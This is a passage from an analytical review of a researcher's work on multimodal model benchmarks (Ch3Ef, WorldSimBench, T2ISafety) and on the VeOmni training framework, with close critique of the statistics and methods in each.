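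The paper's percentages are consistent with a split of 494 helpful, 153 honest and 355 harmless samples. With 153 questions, a score near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. LAMM 1.5 leads LLaVA 1.5 by 2.61 points on the honest samples, a difference of four questions. The average task has only about 22 samples and a margin of about 21 points, so the paper's chart of results by task can reveal only very large differences.

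Shi and colleagues report a correlation between honest and harmless, then describe all three principles as seemingly independent. The overall scores of the twelve open models give a correlation of 0.68 between honest and harmless, where 1 would be a perfect linear relation and 0 none. With only twelve models, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.18 to 0.90, wide enough to fit either description. The true uncertainty may be greater still, since nine of the twelve use LLaMA or its descendant Vicuna as their language model.

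The paper also reports a strong correlation between reasoning (A2) and human values (A3). MMBench scores correlate closely with scores for honesty (0.87), but less with harmlessness (0.58) and only weakly with helpfulness (0.36). The last result is odd if helpfulness depends on skill more than the other two principles do. Perhaps perplexity scoring measured helpfulness badly, as MiniGPT-4's results suggest.

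The paper acknowledges two limitations. Its tasks can't cover every real situation, and having models choose among options measures relative preference, which may not reflect how well they write their own answers. The second limitation is more serious, and the hand grading confirms it. The paper doesn't discuss the small samples or the different scoring of open and commercial models in its main comparison.

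### Whose values

Shi and colleagues concede that harmlessness "lacks a precise and universally accepted definition" for MLLMs. They based their categories on academic surveys, a risk framework from the US standards agency NIST, and the usage policies of OpenAI, Meta and Google. GPT-4V may have benefited, because OpenAI wrote one of the policies and made the model that drafted the questions. But Google's policy was also a source, and Gemini-Pro did poorly, so any such benefit can't explain much of GPT-4V's lead.

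Annotators made the final decisions about which answers were correct. The paper doesn't report how many annotators there were, what their backgrounds were, or how often they agreed. These omissions matter more for questions about insults or religious stereotypes than for questions about whether a dog is in a photograph, because people in different countries may judge an insult or stereotype differently, and only one option can count as correct.

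Later researchers have defined the values they test in other ways. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MultiTrust*, organised their benchmark around five main aspects of trustworthiness. *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?* (2026) gives separate results for 13 values, such as loyalty, fairness and respect for authority. (A VLM, or vision-language model, is an MLLM that takes images.) *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (2026) draws on two earlier datasets in which each picture is classed as morally wrong or not. It uses 1,264 real photographs without captions and 600 synthetic images, so that models can't rely on a caption. Ch3Ef lacks this useful precaution. None of its recipes removes the image, so it is unclear how often a model could recognise a harmful request from the words alone.

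In *MAVEN*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) focus on the values of a whole society rather than a model's conduct. They use six values, which are peace, development, equity, justice, democracy and freedom, and divide each into 12 indicators. They base the values on United Nations human-rights instruments and a psychological theory of cultural values. In their comparison of earlier frameworks, they credit Ch3Ef with using images and giving numerical scores, but say it doesn't cover societal values.

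Ch3Ef also differs from MAVEN in that it evaluates whether a model's own answers are good or bad. MAVEN has the model rate an item from the news or social media on each value, from −2 for a clear violation to +2 for a clear advance. MAVEN's test set has 1,157 items. Three advanced VLMs labelled each item three times, a majority vote combined the labels, and eight people checked them. This could favour models that judge as those three did.

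Even with written sources, someone must still decide whether a given article advances democracy, so it is unclear whose values MAVEN measures. MAVEN is intended for monitoring the media, and one of the two institutions behind it is a laboratory of People's Daily Online, the website of the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper. Zhao and colleagues say their annotators are familiar with different cultural perspectives.

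Models from 2025 did moderately well on MAVEN. Their agreement with the human-checked ratings, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.637 for OpenAI's GPT-5, 0.651 for Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro and 0.702 for ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6-V. The open model GLM-4.5V reached 0.686, so the wide gap between open and commercial models in Ch3Ef does not appear in MAVEN. These scores don't show that current models would do well on Ch3Ef, because a model that can recognise injustice in a news photograph may still help a user act unjustly.

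Evidence on models' own moral judgement is less encouraging. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that safety training in language does not carry over to images. When the models processed visual information, their moral reasoning got worse and their demographic bias increased. If this holds generally, preserving the language model's alignment, as Shi and colleagues proposed in 2024, would not be enough. Developers would also have to do safety training with images.

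## Image and video generators, then training systems, 2024 to 2026

After Ch3Ef, Shi's work on evaluation moved from models that answer in text to models that produce pictures and video. *WorldSimBench* (Qin, Shi and colleagues, 2024) tests whether generated video is realistic enough to guide a robot arm, a car or a player in the video game Minecraft. Yiran Qin and Shi are equal first authors, and Shi's only affiliation on the paper is Beihang. The paper came out in October 2024, and the database entry *Zhelun Shi* lists a version at the ICML conference in 2025.

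The paper treats a video generator as a tool for planning. Given a robot's current view and the instruction to open a drawer, the generator produces a short video of the drawer opening. A second model then works out which movements would make that happen. Qin and colleagues sort models that predict the future into four stages:

- **S0:** the model predicts in text, for example by writing a plan.
- **S1:** the model produces a still image of the expected result.
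- **S2:** the model produces video, and evaluators judge only how it looks.
- **S3:** the model produces video that obeys physical rules and that software can turn into actions. Qin and colleagues call such a model a world simulator.

Ch3Ef belongs to S0 in this scheme. Models at S2 and S3 both produce video, so telling them apart requires a test. WorldSimBench has two tests, one of how the video looks and one of how useful it is for action.

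### Scoring how a video looks

For the appearance test, the team fine-tuned open video generators on footage of Minecraft, real driving and real robots. The robot footage came from RH20T-P, a 2024 dataset whose second author is Shi. It divides robot tasks into basic movements, each with a text instruction.

Annotators then scored the generated videos on 20 dimensions: seven for Minecraft, seven for robots and six for driving. They judged, for example, whether a player moved more slowly in water and whether a car obeyed traffic rules. The resulting dataset has 35,701 entries, each with a video, its instruction, the scores and possible reasons for them. It also includes some real driving videos.

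The team used this dataset to train an automatic judge, the Human Preference Evaluator, by fine-tuning the video MLLM Flash-VStream with LoRA adapters. The judge receives frames from a video, the instruction and the definition of one dimension. It gives a score of 1 or 2 for Minecraft and from 1 to 5 for driving and robots. Qin and colleagues left the annotators' reasons out of training because the reasons varied too much between people.

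The table shows how well the judge and GPT-4o matched human scores. In the last two columns, the judge's training data included no videos from the named generator.

| Setting and measure | GPT-4o | Trained judge | Judge on unseen OpenSora | Judge on unseen Lavie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minecraft, accuracy in % | 72.8 | 89.4 | 71.6 | 87.9 |
| Driving, correlation | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Robots, correlation | 0.07 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.44 |

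The trained judge was clearly better than GPT-4o, but its correlation of 0.43 with human scores is modest. A linear relation with the judge's scores accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in the human scores. The tests on unseen generators were also very small. Accuracies such as 22.2 and 88.8 per cent on single Minecraft dimensions suggest only about nine or ten videos per dimension.

Some high scores came from videos in which little happened. Robot videos scored between 4.3 and 5 out of 5 for the arm's path, but only between 1 and 2.6 for following the instruction. Qin and colleagues explain that the arms moved aimlessly and so had few chances to collide with anything. Similarly, most generators did well on speed in Minecraft because their videos contained few moving objects. A generator that avoids the difficult part of the task therefore still earns considerable credit in an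 average over all dimensions.

### Turning video into action

The action test takes place in simulators and works in a loop:

1. The generator receives an instruction and usually the agent's current view, and produces a short video of what should happen next.
2. A separate video-to-action model turns the video into key presses, a driving path or arm movements.
3. The agent acts for a fixed time. The generator then makes a new video, and the loop repeats.

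In Minecraft, the agent had two and a half minutes to collect wood, dirt or seeds, to travel, or to dig. The Minecraft score below averages the quantities collected, the depth dug and a tenth of the distance travelled. The driving score combines progress along a route with penalties for collisions and other violations. The robot score is the average number of tasks completed in a row, out of five.

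| Generator | Minecraft looks (of 2) | Driving looks (of 5) | Robot looks (of 5) | Minecraft tasks | Driving score | Robot tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSora | 1.79 | 4.40 | 3.85 | 27.80 | – | – |
| Open-Sora-Plan, text only | 1.69 | 2.37 | 3.84 | 26.38 | – | – |
| Lavie | 1.79 | 3.21 | 3.94 | 26.06 | – | – |
| ModelScope | 1.91 | 3.86 | 3.83 | 21.05 | – | – |
| AnimateDiff | 1.40 | 2.37 | 3.82 | 13.10 | – | – |
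| Open-Sora-Plan, text and image | – | – | – | 10.28 | 31.05 | 2.95 |
| EasyAnimate | 1.62 | 1.93 | 3.49 | 4.84 | 17.41 | 2.05 |
| DynamiCrafter | 1.84 | 3.57 | 4.14 | 4.06 | 24.49 | 2.75 |

(The paper gives one set of appearance scores for Open-Sora-Plan without saying which version they describe. The table places them with the text-only version.)

DynamiCrafter is the clearest case of a generator whose videos looked good but guided agents poorly. Its Minecraft videos had the second-highest average score in the appearance test, with full marks for speed and path of movement. But agents guided by it collected an average of only 0.4 logs, compared with 23.5 for Lavie. A difference in training data can't explain the result, because the team fine-tuned DynamiCrafter on the same gameplay recordings for both tests. Its high average appearance score hid a low score for interaction with objects.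 DynamiCrafter and EasyAnimate scored lowest on this measure, at 1.45 each, and were also the two worst generators on the tasks.

Qin and colleagues say that most conclusions from the two tests agree and that DynamiCrafter also excels at driving and robot tasks, but their figures support this only weakly. DynamiCrafter came second of three in both settings, and their appendix says it struggled with driving. None of the three generators completed 40 per cent of the driving routes on average, although the routes were shorter than 150 metres. Each generator had only 20 robot trials, so Open-Sora-Plan's lead over DynamiCrafter in those trials could be chance. The paper's overall conclusion that these generators failed to capture many physical rules and were not yet true world simulators is better supported.

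### What the video-to-action model adds

The action test is meant to measure the generator, but its score also depends on the video-to-action model. If that model carried out each robot task correctly 90 per cent of the time when given perfect video, it would complete a chain of five tasks only 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵ = 0.59), and the other 41 per cent would lower the generator's score even though its video was perfect. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that video-to-action translation needs improvement, particularly for long sequences.

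A weak video-to-action model could also change the ranking. The team used existing models for Minecraft and robots without further training, so neither had adapted to the flaws of generated video. A generator whose videos resembled the video-to-action model's training data could rank higher without being more physically accurate.

A capable second model can instead make the video generator's score too high. The Minecraft model, Steve-1, uses the video only to identify the goal, then chooses its actions from the current view. It can already chop wood, so it might succeed even with a physically implausible video that clearly shows someone chopping.

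Open-Sora-Plan's Minecraft score fell from 26.38 to 10.28 when the generator also received the current view. Qin and colleagues conclude that generators struggle to combine text and image. The videos' short length may help explain the drop, because a video that begins at the player's current position may end before the player reaches a tree, making the goal harder to recognise.

Two controls would help to separate the explanations. Running the video-to-action model on real recordings of successful play would show its best achievable score, and running it on unrelated videos would show how well it does without guidance. The paper reports neither control, so its task scores are best read as results for the video generator and the video-to-action model together.

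### Safety of generated images

*T2ISafety* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) applied automatic judging to the safety of image generators. It tests the pictures a model makes, whereas Ch3Ef's questions on harmlessness tested what a model writes about a picture. The paper appeared at CVPR, a computer-vision conference. Lijun Li and Shi are equal first authors, and Shi's affiliations are again the laboratory and Beihang.

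The benchmark covers fairness in the gender, age and race of the people shown; toxicity, including sexual, hateful, violent and illegal content; and privacy, including public figures, identity documents and intellectual property. The team filtered public prompt collections down to about 70,000 prompts, then assembled 68,000 real and generated images. Two annotators labelled each image independently, and a third joined when they disagreed. This procedure is much clearer than the one reported for Ch3Ef.

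The automatic judge, ImageGuard, is a fine-tuned version of InternLM-XComposer2, the model that chose few harmless answers in Ch3Ef. Its performance is measured mainly by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the judge finds most unsafe images and raises few false alarms. Most of the improvement came from the labelled data. Training on the new images raised F1 from 0.551 to 0.840, and changes to the network and training method added another 0.020.

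| Judge | Toxicity | Privacy | UnsafeDiff | SMID | UnsafeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageGuard | 0.779 | 0.875 | 0.689 | 0.704 | 0.683 |
| GPT-4o | 0.470 | 0.356 | 0.625 | 0.521 | 0.555 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.429 | 0.552 | 0.489 | 0.644 | 0.534 |

The toxicity and privacy columns use T2ISafety's own test images, where a judge also had to name the right category. ImageGuard, unlike the other models, had been trained on those categories. The last three columns use datasets from other teams, which makes the comparison fairer. ImageGuard still led these commercial models there, but by much less. Two specialised judges did better than ImageGuard on the datasets their own developers had built.

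For fairness, Li and colleagues measure how far a generator is from showing every group equally often. If P(x) is the share of group x and there are n groups, the score is:

D = 1 − H(P) / log n, where H(P) = −Σ P(x) log P(x)

A score of 0 means equal shares and 1 means that only one group appears. A generator that showed men in 80 per cent of its pictures and women in 20 per cent would score 0.28. Reversing the shares would give the same score, so it doesn't show which group appears less often. A score computed over all prompts together could also hide stereotypes, because the total could be balanced even if every engineer were a man and every nurse a woman.

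The team tested 12 diffusion models, which create a picture by gradually removing noise, and three models that both interpret and generate images. Race was usually the least balanced attribute, with scores from 0.204 for Stable Diffusion 3 to 0.833 for Pixart-α. Stable Diffusion XL produced safe images for 82.6 per cent of the toxicity prompts, and no other model exceeded 65 per cent. The team chose prompts related to unsafe subjects, so these rates don't describe ordinary use.

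Newer models weren't reliably safer. Stable Diffusion 3 had a privacy rate of 34.0 per cent, compared with 47.7 per cent for version 1.4. Stable Diffusion XL had the highest privacy rate of the diffusion models, at 67.2 per cent, but two of the three non-diffusion models scored higher. A model can have a high privacy rate because it generates faces too poorly for a celebrity to be recognisable, so the rate doesn't measure deliberate protection alone.

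Methods for removing unsafe concepts from a trained model helped considerably. On the toxicity prompts, the best of the four, MACE, raised the share of Stable Diffusion 1.5 images classified as safe by ImageGuard from 52.7 to 79.9 per cent.

Shi also worked on reducing hallucinations in MLLMs, one of the problems that ChEF and Ch3Ef had measured. Shi's publication list includes *A Topic-level Self-Correctional Approach to Mitigate Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2024).

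### VeOmni and the move to ByteDance

Shi's next documented project was about training models rather than evaluating them. *VeOmni* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes software for training "omni-modal" models, which can take in and produce several types of media. Shi is the third of 12 authors, all at ByteDance Seed, the AI research team of the company behind TikTok.

Such a model extends LAMM's design with video and sound encoders and with decoders that turn the language model's output into pictures or other media. Large models don't fit on one graphics processor (GPU), so many GPUs share the work and exchange intermediate results. Older training software mixes the instructions for these exchanges into the code that defines the model, so a researcher who adds a sound encoder may also have to rewrite those instructions.

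In VeOmni, the model code contains only the model's calculations. The user chooses how to divide the work in separate settings, and the software adds the necessary communication. It can combine three methods:

- **Sharding:** each GPU permanently stores only part of the model's parameters and collects the rest when a layer needs them.
- **Sequence parallelism:** each GPU handles part of a long input. For attention, which relates every token to the others, the GPUs exchange data so that each has the whole sequence for some of the attention heads. They then switch back.
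- **Expert parallelism:** in a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many subnetworks, or "experts". The GPUs hold different experts and send tokens to the right ones.

The paper's main reported result is that a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, trained on 128 GPUs, processed over 2,800 tokens per second per GPU and handled sequences of up to 160,000 tokens. The detailed measurements suggest that it didn't do both at once. The underlying language model trained at 2,853 tokens per second with sequences of 16,000 tokens, but at only 1,075 with sequences of 128,000. At the faster speed, the GPUs performed useful calculations at 10.74 per cent of their theoretical maximum rate, while models without the mixture-of-experts design often exceeded 40 per cent.

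Ma and colleagues say no other software supported full omni-modal training, so they compared VeOmni with TorchTitan, another training system, on text-only models. VeOmni was 5 to 36 per cent faster wherever both systems could run. It also handled some long sequences on which TorchTitan ran out of memory, although TorchTitan used slightly less memory in several short-sequence tests. This is good evidence of efficient engineering, but it doesn't measure VeOmni's advantage on the multimodal training it was built for.

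Separating model code from distributed code may matter more in practice than raw speed. In its announcement, ByteDance Seed (2025) reported that preparing a new type of vision-language model for training had taken more than a week and now took a day. This is the developer's own estimate, without a controlled comparison. The paper shows that training error fell steadily for three omni-modal models, but it doesn't test how good the finished models were.

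The conference version, renamed *OmniScale* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), adds that Shi was one of six equal contributors and gives a ByteDance e-mail address. The AAAI proceedings published it on 14 March 2026, which makes ByteDance Seed Shi's last documented affiliation. Neither version gives a job title, so it is unclear whether Shi was a permanent employee or, as in the LAMM project, an intern.

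ByteDance has also used VeOmni outside the paper's experiments. According to ByteDance Seed, the UI-TARS-1.5 team used it to train their multimodal agent on sequences of more than 128,000 tokens, which had previously caused memory problems. The project's documentation, *Welcome to VeOmni*, also describes using it with verl, another training framework, for distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's output.

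There is less evidence that people outside the company use VeOmni. Its code repository had just over 500 stars in August 2025. By late April 2026 it had 1,866 stars and had been copied 183 times, according to Ecosyste.ms' *VeOmni* page. The *LongCat-Flash-Omni Technical Report* (2025) also cites VeOmni. The stars show interest, but neither they nor the citation establishes that anyone has trained a model with the software.
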